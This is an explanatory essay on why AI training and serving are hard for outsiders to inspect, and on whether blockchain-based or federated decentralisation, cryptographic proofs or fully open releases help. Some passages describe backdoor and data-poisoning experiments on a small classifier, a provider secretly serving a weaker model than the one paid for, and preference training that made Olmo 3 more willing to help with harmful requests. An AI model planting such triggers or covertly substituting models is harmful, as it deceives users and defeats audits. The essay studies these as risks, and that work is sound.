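# Opacity in centralised AI development, and whether decentralised designs can make it more transparent

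## How a large AI model is made, and what it means to inspect the process

Opacity in AI development is the difficulty outsiders have in finding out, or checking, how a company built a model and what the company runs when a user asks a question. Most leading models come from centralised development, in which one organisation controls the data, training and serving. Decentralised AI designs would divide this work among many independent parties under shared rules. Advocates expect this to make the work easier to inspect. Critics reply that a single developer could publish its materials, or prove what it did, and keep control. Weighing these positions requires knowing what there is to inspect.

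Most of the models discussed here are large language models, programs that write text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. What a model has learned is stored in its parameters, also called weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts.

### From raw text to an answer

The companies with the strongest models say little about how they make them, so the best guide is a developer that publishes nearly everything. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, documents six models, the largest with about 375 billion parameters.

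Work begins with data. The team gathered web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and text in many languages, and added roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, which other models wrote. It then chose the proportions by predicting how each mixture would score at full scale. Outsiders normally see only a description by category. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, covers the data in one paragraph. It describes a "proprietary mix" of public web material, public and private datasets and synthetic text, which staff cleaned with methods such as removing duplicates. European Union law requires somewhat more. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content on a common template. In December 2026, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by researchers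 in Dublin, listed 80 such summaries and another 46 models that seemed to need one but had none the researchers could find. The graded summaries from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all received a C or C+ for transparency.

Pre-training comes next and uses most of the computing power. Developers run sequences of text through an untrained model and adjust its parameters so that it predicts each next token better. The largest K2-Horizon model was pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. A shorter stage, mid-training, then used about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text and increased the amount of text the model can process at once from 32,000 tokens to 512,000. Outsiders usually see nothing during a run and only a few figures afterwards, even when the developer gives the finished model away. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documents for 41 releases with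 public weights against 24 criteria. All 41 named the stages of training and 37 gave the size of the data, but only two reported the computing power used for the final run in enough detail.

Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant. For its largest model, the K2-Horizon team trained five specialist versions by reinforcement learning. In this method, the model acts in a setting such as a search engine or a simulated customer conversation, a checker scores the outcome, and training favours whatever scored well. The team then merged the five into one model and corrected remaining faults with worked demonstrations. Choices at this stage shape much of what users notice, including what a model refuses to do. Anthropic describes this stage for Fable 5.1 in one sentence, which states the aim of matching the values in its published constitution. Later in the card, Anthropic reports problems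 it found in its training environments, but readers cannot examine those environments.

Evaluation, the testing of the model, is the part outsiders see best. The same card includes about 200 pages on it. Anthropic ran most of these tests in-house and also engaged external evaluators, and anyone with access to the model can repeat the public tests. Outsiders can seldom tell whether the test questions were already in the training data. If they were, a high score may reflect memorisation. None of the 41 releases that Islam and Zaman audited met their criterion for reporting this overlap.

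The last step, inference, is running the finished model to produce answers. A user sends text to the company's computers and receives a reply, but cannot see how it was produced. The model that replies may not be the one the user chose. In its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5, Anthropic explains that certain topics, including cybersecurity and biology, trigger a safeguard. The company's apps then send the request to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8 at the time, and notify the user. Two days after launch, Anthropic changed how one of these safeguards behaved and recorded the change in the card. Users knew about the switching and the later change because the company chose to disclose them.

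### Four things called transparency

Suppose a novelist asks a company whether it trained its model on a particular novel, and the company says no. People who call for transparency could want any of four things in this case, and each would give the novelist very different grounds for believing the answer.

Disclosure is the company's own statement, which the novelist must take on trust. It can also be too vague to show whether a particular book was used. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 puts the text at more than 10 trillion tokens and names Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, as one source. It mentions commercially licensed datasets without naming them, and says that part of the data "comes from acquired physical texts". A more detailed statement would be of limited help because, as *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026)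 points out, descriptions of a dataset are hard to verify without access to the whole of it.

Access means that the novelist, or someone acting for them, can examine the material. With the full dataset, this is mostly a text search, but it needs a rule for when two passages count as the same. The usual rule is that they share a run of consecutive tokens. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) shows that such a rule can mislead. The researchers took passages that a model could recite, removed them from its training data and trained again, and the new model could still complete some of them word for word. A search that finds no match therefore leaves open whether the model learned the text from near-copies.

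Far more often, outsiders have access only to the weights. Such models are said to have "open weights", though their data and training process may stay secret. Researchers can then prompt the model to see whether it produces passages of the novel. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) treats a recovered passage as evidence that the passage was in the training data, but not that the whole book was, since long quotations also circulate on the web. The researchers knew from other sources that the training data for Meta's Llama models included Books3, a collection of books, but they call such knowledge a rare exception.

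The company's denial is harder to test than an accusation would be. A model that cannot recite a novel may still have been trained on it. Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026) therefore stress in *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* that failing to detect a text is no evidence of its absence. Their alternative ranks the documents in a collection by how well a model predicts them. Two models that were not trained on the collection tend to produce similar rankings, and training on it disturbs the ranking. In one trial, the correlation between two models' rankings of Wikipedia articles fell from 0.84 to 0.25 after one of them was trained on those articles. The full test compares the suspect model with a reference model that was not trained on the texts, and with a copy of the reference model that was. It requires the suspect model's token probabilities, which only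 some commercial services provide. It also needs a collection of at least a hundred or so documents and gives a statistical result, so it is better suited to a publisher's catalogue than to one novel.

Reproducibility allows a stronger check than access alone, because a published dataset might not be the one the developer used. If the developer also releases its code, settings and logs, someone else can repeat the training and compare the results. *K2-Horizon* comes with 21.6 terabytes of training data and 380 checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved at intervals during training. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a Swiss public model, says readers can retrace every stage from released files. A full rerun costs about as much as the original, but a sceptic can use checkpoints to repeat only part of it. Such releases are unusual. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined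 sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source.

Developers can also give access to material without adequately disclosing what it contains. All 14 fully open releases in Islam and Zaman's audit supplied training code and enough to reconstruct the data, yet none reported the mix of languages to the required standard. A casual reader would not learn the mix, although a researcher could work it out from the files.

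Verification lets someone who does not trust the developer confirm one specific claim. Ideally, the company could prove to the novelist that the book is not in the training data without revealing anything else. Cryptographic tools might make this possible.

### Tools for checking a claim

A hash is a short string of characters that a standard procedure computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

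A commitment lets a developer fix a file's content in advance without revealing it. The developer combines the file with a secret random number, computes a fingerprint (a hash) from the two and publishes the fingerprint. The random number stops outsiders from guessing the content by hashing likely candidates. If the developer later reveals the file and the number, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and check whether the file has changed.

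A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a computation was correct while keeping its inputs secret. *ZKBoost* (2026), which applies the technique to a much simpler kind of model than a language model, defines what a proof of training must guarantee. An honest developer can always produce a valid proof. A developer who produces a valid proof must have a dataset from which the stated procedure yields the model. The proof reveals nothing about the data or the model beyond the published commitments.

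These pieces make it possible, at least in theory, to answer the novelist's question. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a scheme called ZkAudit in which the developer commits to its dataset and weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can later request a computation over the committed data, such as a search for the novel, and receive the result with a proof that it is correct. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a certificate with a similar purpose. The developer keeps a chain of records that can only grow, and a verifier uses it to check whether a given sample went into training. Both schemes answer only the exact question asked, so a search for matching text would miss a close paraphrase.

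Another approach uses trusted hardware, a chip with a protected area that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. The chip signs a statement identifying the program it is running, usually by its hash, and an outsider can check the signature against the manufacturer's keys. The outsider then relies on the manufacturer, and on nobody having broken into the chip, instead of on the developer.

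A company working alone could use all of these tools by publishing commitments, issuing proofs and running its models on trusted hardware.

### Who controls a training run

Large training runs already use many machines. Each machine works out how the parameters should change to fit its share of the data, and something has to combine these updates into one model. Four arrangements differ in who computes the updates and who combines them.

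| Arrangement | Who holds the data | Who combines the updates | Who sets the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | One organisation | The same organisation | The same organisation |
| Distributed | One organisation, which splits the data or the model across machines | Software that the organisation runs | The same organisation |
| Federated | Each participant keeps its own | A central server | Whoever runs the server |
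| Decentralised | Independent participants | The participants among themselves, often with others checking | A shared protocol that no single party controls |

Training a model on machines at several sites does not by itself decentralise control. Kersic and Turkanovic (2024), in *A Review on Building Blocks of Decentralized Artificial Intelligence*, class distributed AI as still heavily centralised because one entity owns and coordinates the devices. A company that trains a model across five data centres is just as opaque as one that uses a single data centre. Federated learning changes more, because participants such as hospitals can contribute to a model without handing over their patients' records, but the operator of the central server still decides what to train and how.

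In a decentralised run, participants can train without that server. Each takes a training step on its own data, sends the adjusted parameters to its neighbours in the network, and replaces its copy with a weighted average of theirs. Lui, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, note that under mild conditions all the copies settle on the same optimum. One condition they list is convexity, which means roughly that the problem has a single valley to descend into. Large neural networks do not satisfy it, so whether the method works for them has to be tested by experiment.

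Strangers who train a model together also need a way to keep records, pay one another and punish cheats, and most projects use a blockchain for this. A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers. It groups entries into blocks, and each block contains the hash of the one before, so a change to an old entry breaks every later link and can be detected by comparing copies. The ledger preserves entries whether or not they are true. Lui and colleagues point out that a permanent record helps auditors but cannot by itself keep out poisoned data, which is material planted to corrupt the model.

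A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that runs when set conditions are met. It might pay a contributor once enough validators, the participants who score or check the work of others, have approved an update. Participants lock up tokens, the network's own currency, as a deposit called a stake. A larger stake gives a participant proportionally more influence, and the network can take the tokens away if the participant cheats. Token holders who do not want to check work themselves can lend their stake to someone who does.

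The term "decentralised" is used loosely. Lui and colleagues count a system as decentralised AI if it is decentralised in some or all of five dimensions: data, computing, model ownership, rewards and governance. A network could therefore qualify by spreading its computing widely, even if one company decides every change to the rules.

### Where the positions part

Advocates and critics of decentralised AI can agree on everything above. They divide on these questions:

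- Do developers keep their work secret because of how they make money, or for reasons that would also apply to a decentralised network?
- Can a shared record show what data went into a model, when someone has to make the entries and might leave things out?
- Can outsiders check a training run without repeating it?
- Can users confirm which model answered them?
- Can independent participants, linked by ordinary internet connections, train models on the scale of the leading ones?
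- Are the decentralised networks that already exist open to inspection, and does anyone use them for real work?

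## The case for decentralised AI

Advocates of decentralised AI argue that centralised development is opaque because one company controls it. A company that holds the training data, writes the rules and pays everyone who works on a model also decides what outsiders may see. It may publish a great deal, but it chooses what to publish and can stop at any time, so outsiders depend on the goodwill of the company they want to check. The advocates propose dividing this control so that different people supply the data, train the model, check the work and vote on the rules, and none of them can rewrite the record alone.

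### Why advocates want to divide control

Any large training project needs a rule for rewarding contributors and a rule for making decisions. Lui and colleagues argue that when a single provider runs the project, it sets both rules itself. Customers then have no independent way to check that the provider does what it promises. For example, it might charge for a premium model while secretly serving a much weaker one. The MIT Media Lab's *Decentralized AI Roundtable* concludes more generally that auditing a model throughout its life requires several separate organisations.

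Voluntary openness does not satisfy these advocates, because a company can reverse a voluntary policy. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees petitioned against the use of the company's technology in autonomous warfare, and management gave up a military contract. *Is Decentralized AI Safer?* (Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan, 2022) points out that the employees had no real vote, so management could still change its mind. The paper proposes giving such decisions to a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, whose members cast binding votes with tokens. It also proposes using a blockchain to record retraining and code changes and to keep a public register of AI accidents, much as aviation shares data on its failures. Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan worked at Algovera, which uses blockchain voting to fund AI projects and funded the paper with a grant.

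*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports an economic version of the argument. If an online platform promises to show few advertisements, users have little reason to believe it, since the platform will earn more by breaking the promise later. If the platform hands the decision to its users in a way they can verify, the promise becomes believable, and the platform may even profit from giving up that power.

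The best reason to think that decentralisation could add something to a company's own records is that it could make the company's promises harder to break. A developer that publishes a commitment to a file fixes the content of that file, but it can still withhold the next one or change its rules next year. It would have less freedom to do so if independent validators had to approve each new version under rules the developer could not change. Contracts and laws can also bind a company, so this argument supports dividing control only as one way to make a promise credible.

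Industry groups promise more. Jean-Philippe Beaudet, writing for the Digital Chamber, an American blockchain trade association, says that a public history of a model's data, versions and approvals "replaces black-box opacity with transparent accountability". Beaudet imagines an open-source language model where every change appears in a public log and token holders can vote to undo an update. This model would still run on a permissioned blockchain, where someone controls who may take part.

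### A formal model of a decentralised system

Lui and colleagues give the most precise account of what such a system would contain, in a definition with ten parts. They also have a stake in the subject, since some of them work at FLock.io, one of the projects they survey, and others at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain and helped to fund the work.

| Symbol | Meaning |
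|---|---|
| $M$ | Miners, who contribute data, computing, training or inference |
| $G$ | The network of links between miners, with weights $W$ that set how much each miner counts the others' parameters |
| $D_i$ | The private data of miner $i$ |
| $\Theta$ | The set of possible parameter values, from which each miner holds its own copy, $\theta_i$ |
| $P$ | The task-proposing mechanism, which turns a submitted task into a goal for training |
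| $\Pi$ | The incentive rule, which divides the rewards |
| $\Gamma$ | The governance rule, which settles changes to the protocol, the choice of validators and disputes |
| $V_{\text{val}}$ | Validators, who verify contributions and record checkpoints on the blockchain |
| $D_{\text{del}}$ | Delegators, who lock up stake in support of others |
| $\delta$ | The list of which miners or validators each delegator backs |

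*AIArena* (2024) describes a platform that puts these roles into practice. Task creators define a job and choose the methods for training and testing. Training nodes (the equivalent of miners) and validators must stake tokens before they can take part. Training nodes' rewards depend on their stake and on how validators score their performance. Delegators do no training or validation but receive a share of the earnings of the participants they back.

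Lui and colleagues divide the life of a model into four phases, two of which have confusing names. During task proposing, participants submit possible jobs and the network decides which to accept. "Pre-training" means gathering data and computing power before training starts, whereas AI developers use the word for the first and largest stage of training. "On-training" covers the training and the validators' checks. "Post-training" covers rewards and everything people do with the finished model, including inference and sale. AI developers use that word for the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

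The mathematics of the model concerns the on-training phase. Each miner starts round $k$ with its own copy of the parameters and improves it on its own data:

$$\theta_i^{(k+\frac{1}{2})} = \theta_i^{(k)} - \eta\,\nabla L_i\big(\theta_i^{(k)}\big)$$

Here $\theta_i^{(k)}$ is miner $i$'s copy at the start of the round, and $L_i$ is the average error of that copy on the miner's data. The gradient, $\nabla L_i$, gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, so the miner subtracts it to reduce the error. The learning rate, $\eta$, sets the size of the step. The label $k+\frac{1}{2}$ marks the halfway point of the round, after the miner has trained but before it has received anything from the others.

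The miners then exchange copies with their neighbours, and each takes a weighted average. With $n$ miners in all, miner $i$ ends the round with:

$$\theta_i^{(k+1)} = W_{i1}\,\theta_1^{(k+\frac{1}{2})} + W_{i2}\,\theta_2^{(k+\frac{1}{2})} + \dots + W_{in}\,\theta_n^{(k+\frac{1}{2})}$$

The weight $W_{ij}$ is how much miner $i$ counts miner $j$'s copy, and is zero if the two have no link. For the copies to converge, the network must be connected, and the weights in every row and column of $W$ should add up to one. Suppose three linked miners hold the values 2, 4 and 9 for a single parameter. Each gives a weight of one half to its own value and one quarter to each of the others. After one exchange they hold 4.25, 4.75 and 6. Their average is still 5, but the gap between the highest and lowest has shrunk from 7 to 1.75. If the problem is also convex, repeated rounds lead every miner to the parameters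 that minimise the total error over everyone's data.

These formulas assume honest participants. A miner could skip the training and send random numbers, which the averaging would spread through the network. This is why the model includes validators and stake. The model is more useful for showing the roles participants play than for describing existing networks, many of which do not train by averaging neighbours' copies. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* found that in one project on Bittensor, a large decentralised network, each miner was expected to produce a trained model alone and compete for rewards.

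### Following a dataset from registration to an answer

Advocates base their claim about transparency on the records these participants leave. In a hypothetical case, a group of translators owns 200,000 Welsh sentences with English translations and wants to offer them for training.

The translators first register the dataset. Storing and processing large files on a blockchain is expensive, so they record only a fingerprint. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) computes this fingerprint with a Merkle tree. It hashes every document, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until one hash, the root, remains. Changing any sentence therefore changes the root. The translators publish the root under their account with a licence and a date. Anyone who later obtains the dataset can confirm that it is the one they registered and that it existed by that date.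 The translators can also show that one sentence belongs to the dataset by revealing the sentence and 18 hashes. The entry does not establish that they wrote the text or had the right to license it.

A developer then posts a training job that names the dataset and states how validators will test the work and how much the job pays. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes designs that put data, preparation code, settings and model files under one Merkle root and record the root on a ledger. Outsiders can confirm that the developer fixed the job's terms before training began, but they cannot tell from the entry whether the miners will use the Welsh sentences or what else they might add.

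Validators test each update that miners submit and record a score beside its fingerprint. A smart contract pays the miners according to the published rule. An outsider can see which validators approved which update and check that the payments match the scores. Whether the scores deserve trust depends on how the validators test and who holds the stake behind them.

When the validators accept a new version of the model, they record a hash, or fingerprint, of its parameters. Anyone with a copy of the weights can hash them and confirm that they match the approved checkpoint. Computers can differ slightly in the last digits of a calculation, which would change the hash, so Xu and colleagues first round the parameters to eight decimal places. Their ledger also chains its entries together, so that anyone who later removes a recorded checkpoint can be detected. They built their prototype around a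 simple statistical classifier, which is far smaller than a language model.

Months later, a customer asks the finished service to translate a letter. The operator records commitments to the letter and the translation, together with the checkpoint's fingerprint. *Blockchain as a Platform for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency* (Akther, Arobee and colleagues, 2025) proposes similar logs of a system's inputs, outputs and model versions. The customer can follow the fingerprints back from the translation to the checkpoint, the scores, the job and the Welsh dataset. The operator cannot later claim to have named a different model, but it could have named the wrong one at the time. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* makes this objection to on-chain records of answers, arguing that proving a particular model ran takes trusted hardware or computationally intensive cryptography.

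All of these entries would look the same if one miner had also trained on pirated books. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their ledger protects the integrity of records but doesn't prove that the training was computed correctly. Dividing control guards against some lies better than others. A developer that wanted to substitute another checkpoint would need the validators' cooperation, but a miner can leave pirated books out of the record alone. A false entry does at least remain under the account that made it, where later evidence can contradict it.

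Fingerprints are also of little use to people who cannot obtain the files. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that existing systems seem to keep much of their training data and many of their checkpoints off the blockchain, often where users cannot access them directly. An outsider can then see that the fingerprint has not changed, but has no file to compare it with.

### What existing projects decentralise

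Few projects attempt the whole chain. Lui and colleagues list nearly fifty, and most of them handle a single stage.

Vana and Ocean are data networks that represent datasets as tokens, through which contributors can earn fees. Vana's validators score the data, while Ocean uses smart contracts to control who can open encrypted files.

Bittensor and FLock focus on training. Bittensor contains many markets, called subnets, whose owners set their own reward rules. Validators' scores determine each miner's share of the network's TAO tokens. FLock sends validators test data from each task's creator and rewards them for scoring accurately.

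ORA and Ritual aim to make inference checkable. ORA treats an answer as correct unless someone challenges it, in which case a fraud-proof procedure settles the dispute. Ritual lets machines support their answers with trusted hardware or zero-knowledge proofs, according to *HadAgent* (2026), a proposal for a rival network. *HadAgent* describes zero-knowledge proofs as requiring too much computation to be practical for large models.

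Decentralised AI does not have to involve a crypto token. In *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, Singh, Lu and colleagues compare their MIT Media Lab proposal to the internet, where anyone who follows the common standards can open a website. They call for similar standards for privacy, verification, incentives, coordination and ease of use. Blockchains could supply some of the tools, but the paper argues that they leave several of these problems unsolved.

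The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, has proposed another design without a token. Its *Project Tapestry* (2026) sets out a plan for institutions in different countries to train a shared model. It starts from a complaint by Yann LeCun, the project's chief science adviser, about open weights: "Most of the world downloads the result. Almost no one shapes the process." The AI Alliance said at the project's launch that the institution that creates an open-weight model usually still makes the core decisions about training data, objectives and evaluation.

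Each Tapestry partner keeps its own computers and sensitive data. It trains a copy of the model locally and sends only the weights to a core, which merges them with the other partners' and returns an improved model. Partners may then build versions they own outright. The project says no single authority will control the run, but its operating model calls for "centralized technical integration". The training is therefore closer to federated learning with shared governance. In autumn 2026 the project was still setting up its initial governance.

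The Alliance published its first results on 1 September 2026, from two trials across four sites in India, Australia and the United States. No training data moved between sites. When the sites merged their weights half as often for the same total amount of training, the result was about a third worse. The Indian site had more computing and network capacity than the Australian one, finished training on its data first, and took in only a couple of its partner's updates. Sites that lost contact with a partner could keep training. An attempt to adapt a model to local culture changed its answers to surveys about values but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use. The project plans to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026, and to start a frontier-scale effort in summer 2027 at the earliest, if it can find the computing power, data and money.

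Keeping data within each institution has mixed effects on transparency. More institutions take part in building the model, so knowledge of the process is less concentrated. But neither the public nor the other partners can read the sensitive data behind an update. Partners instead disclose details of what they contribute, including its origin, licence and privacy status. The model could also memorise the data and leak it. In the AI Alliance's *The Week AI Sovereignty Became an Engineering Discipline*, Dean Wampler of IBM lists preventing such memorisation among the hard problems, along with uneven hardware and merging updates.

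*Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, an October 2026 report from the Decentralization Research Center, is a wider survey that draws on 36 interviews and nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards. It found working alternatives everywhere except in chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training, and it argues that these alternatives do not depend on matching the strongest models. This is reasonable for someone who wants a usable AI system outside the large companies, but it helps less with inspecting the leading closed models, because running a separate network does not show how those models were trained.

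### Limits the advocates accept

Lui and colleagues accept that a permanent record cannot keep out poisoned data, and they tested several defences on a small image classifier. They planted a backdoor in its training pictures of clothing, so that a patch of nine pixels would make the model label an item as a sneaker. With 0.5 per cent of the pictures poisoned, the attack succeeded 98.4 per cent of the time, while accuracy on clean pictures stayed at 91.7 per cent. The most effective defence, which limits how much any single example can influence the model, cut the attack's success rate to 51.3 per cent, but it also lowered accuracy to 84.5 per cent and more than tripled the training time. With 5 per cent of the pictures poisoned, the attack succeeded 98 per cent of the time despite this defence. The experiment ran on one laptop. A company that gathers data from the web faces the same threat,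 but an open network also has to accept work from strangers whom it pays.

Public records also create privacy problems. Blockchains are visible to everyone by default, which rules out posting patient records or confidential company documents. Fingerprints and zero-knowledge proofs can hide the contents, but Singh and colleagues consider secure computation over data from many owners infeasible in practice so far. They also want contributors to be able to withdraw their data and verify that a model has "unlearned" it. A permanent ledger is hard to reconcile with this goal if it holds anything more revealing than a fingerprint.

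Privacy can also weaken accountability. Singh and colleagues warn that anonymous participants can poison a system without consequences, and that blame is harder to assign when no central authority is responsible for the result. A company that misdescribes its training data can at least be identified. Clifton and colleagues add that one person can open many accounts and pose as many participants. This is a problem for the case for dividing control, which depends on the checkers being independent.

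A complete history of a model's development would show how it was made, but not why it gives a particular answer. Writers who promise to open the "black box" often confuse the two. Clifton and colleagues distinguish them, and list poor explainability among the problems that decentralised AI shares with centralised AI.

Control can also become concentrated again after a project has decentralised it. In *Counterweights and Complementarities*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) present blockchain as a counterweight to the power of large AI companies, but accept that using it "does not guarantee decentralization". Singh and colleagues point to cryptocurrency, where much activity came to depend on a few large exchanges. They do not expect to prevent dominant intermediaries from emerging, and rely on open standards to let users switch to a rival.

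## The case for transparency without decentralisation

A developer can let outsiders inspect its work without giving up control of it. Supporters of open development want one organisation to publish its data, code, logs and decisions along with the weights, ideally during the work. A rival approach, which could be called checked secrecy, is for a developer to keep its data and weights private but give regulators, auditors or users evidence they can test.

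### A training run in public

The most ambitious example of open development is Marin, which David Hall and Percy Liang started at Stanford University in 2024. Ten people now work on it full-time at Open Athena, a non-profit. In August 2026 they began to train a model with 535 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active for any one token. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) directs readers to a page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that sets out the architecture, the data and the predicted loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Anyone could follow the actual loss on a public dashboard during training.

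Earlier projects had also released logs and checkpoints. A Chinese news report, Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026), describes Marin as unusual for publishing its working records, including failed experiments, before anyone knows whether the run will succeed. According to Huxiu, the team first trained four smaller models, using about 1 per cent of the computing planned for the large one. These trials exposed a fault that might have made the full run diverge, and the team corrected it.

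The team also published a forecast of the large model's score on Paloma, a standard benchmark. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) explains that the forecast came from runs 300 times smaller. A company that reports only after training can omit failed attempts and choose the tests on which its model did best. A public forecast makes this harder because readers know in advance which number to look for. The forecast is a weaker test of the original recipe, since the team planned to keep improving the model during the run and so treated the forecast as a minimum. The team did change the data mixture during training, and its published loss curve marks where it did so.

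Pre-training of the Marin model ended on 5 November 2026, after 18 trillion tokens. Four days later Dial (2026), the engineer who led the design, explained the choices behind it in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*. Dial says the team had 768 Nvidia GB200 chips and a December deadline, and that both strongly influenced the model's size. The post also lists mistakes. For example, in about a tenth of runs, a calculation split across several chips occasionally went wrong and made the values in one part of the model collapse. Closed developers presumably run into similar faults, but outsiders rarely hear about them.

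The live figures still come from Marin's own computers, and checking them with a full rerun would occupy the same 768 chips for about eighty days.

### What Marin means by open data

Marin's data came from 152 open datasets totalling 25.25 trillion tokens. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026), written by the engineer in charge of the data, describes how the team removed 2.13 trillion tokens of duplicates, then discarded any document that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark's answers. The second step keeps test answers out of the training data, though it could miss reworded ones.

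The team sorted what remained into 200 groups by topic and quality, and ran just over 1,000 small training experiments to decide how often to draw on each group. The list of sources, the processing code and the results of these experiments are public.

Marin does not republish the datasets it uses, but its catalogue records where each one came from and, where possible, the exact version. If the creator of a dataset withdraws some of it, anyone who runs Marin's code afterwards will get slightly different data. This already happens with Stack v3, a collection of code whose maintainers remove material when programmers ask them to. Held accepts the loss of exact reproducibility so that creators keep control of their work. Even a very open developer may therefore be unable to give a novelist or an auditor the exact text it used.

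### Why open weights are not enough

Outsiders can run, test and adapt a model with open weights, but if it behaves badly, they cannot look up which part of the training was responsible.

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, had much more information when it investigated Olmo 3. This is the flagship model of Ai2, an American non-profit that publishes its training data, code and checkpoints. Goodfire examined preference training, in which developers show a model pairs of answers and train it towards the better one. This stage had improved Olmo 3 overall but made it more willing to help with harmful requests, such as those for dangerous instructions presented as fiction. Ai2 reports that Goodfire traced part of the problem to individual pairs in the published data, where the preferred answer complied and the rejected answer did not. Goodfire could then change the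 data, repeat the training and measure the effect.

The same method found a change that nobody had thought to look for. Preference training had made the model more likely to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. The discovery is trivial, but no ordinary safety test would have covered it. Ai2 has an interest in publicising this success, but the files are available to anyone who wants to check Goodfire's work. Ai2 lists other outsiders who have used them to find gaps in medical knowledge and reuse of human-written text.

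Ai2's November 2025 announcement, *Olmo 3*, promised the "model flow", meaning every stage of development, and a way to trace results back to the training data. A year later the institute released five much smaller models, from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* lists the training data, code, evaluation results and 1,707 checkpoints released with them. Pre-training the smallest model takes about a day on one machine with eight processors, and the largest takes about a week on 16 such machines. A university laboratory could therefore repeat the smallest run from the beginning, which few could do for Marin's large model.

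Small models are useful stand-ins only if larger ones behave similarly. Ai2 fitted a trend to the four smaller models and predicted the score of the fifth to within 0.3 points. That is encouraging over a tenfold range of sizes, but it is unclear how much this method can reveal about models hundreds of times larger.

Apertus, the Swiss public model, shows that a government-backed project can be as open as one run by a charity. According to Mozilla, a public consortium trained it on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

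### Why fully open models lag behind

On 29 October 2026 Marin released Snowball, a model with 67 billion parameters, of which about 2 billion are active at a time. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that everything needed to reproduce it is public on GitHub and the chat service Discord. The team estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the open-weight frontier for models of similar size. The estimate is based on the team's own public evaluation policy, under which Snowball performs about as well as GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Snowball's average rank was slightly better, 8.13 against 8.93, but the difference was not statistically significant, since that would require a gap of more than 4.14.

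Mozilla estimates that the strongest open-weight models are themselves about four months behind the closed ones. Someone who insists on full openness therefore has to accept a noticeably weaker model. Openness may not be the cause of the weakness, since Marin also has far fewer people and computers than the leading companies.

Feuer and colleagues kept an exceptionally detailed record of Snowball's post-training. They made over 100 post-trained versions and tracked the data, code, experiments and decisions behind each. The released model descends from 14 of them, most of which had become worse on at least some tests. Researchers outside Stanford and Open Athena also made substantial contributions for the first time.

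The team lacked good public data for reinforcement learning. In *There is no posttraining data commons* (2026), Hall attributes the shortage to the fact that post-training uses tasks rather than the documents used in pre-training. People had already put an enormous number of documents online for other reasons, but tasks are harder to preserve. Each task needs a setting in which the model can act, a statement of what someone wants, a set of tools, a way to grade the outcome, and a way for the model to start again from exactly the same point.

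Software comes closest, because programmers already keep old versions of their programs, describe faults in writing and write automatic tests. Even there, most of the material is unusable. Hall recounts that SWE-bench, a well-known set of programming tasks, began with more than 90,000 proposed changes to 12 open-source projects. Only 11,407 had both a clear purpose and a test, and only 2,294 of those would run. OpenAI later paid 93 programmers to review 1,699 of the tasks, and they flagged more than two thirds as faulty. The review produced a "verified" set of 500, but a later audit found that about a sixth of those did not work either.

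Feuer says other new laboratories buy private datasets from brokers, which does not help a project that wants to publish everything. Nathan Lambert, who runs a non-profit devoted to post-training, warns in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026) that the full process is rapidly becoming unaffordable for outsiders. He also lists open environments for reinforcement learning among the field's most neglected questions in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (2026).

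One possible remedy is to generate the tasks automatically. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, from December 2026, presents a small research assistant trained entirely in simulated search environments built by a program. Search suits this approach because the developer can decide in advance what there is to find. Many other kinds of work do not have such a clear answer.

A decentralised network would face the same shortage, although it could pay strangers for tasks. Someone would then need to check those tasks, and the history of SWE-bench suggests that checking would be slow and expensive.

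### The argument for checked secrecy

Open development does not suit every model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back or control who uses them. In early 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model to the public because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software. Publishing the weights would have made that ability available to anyone, but outsiders still had good reason to want evidence about how the company trained, tested and ran the model.

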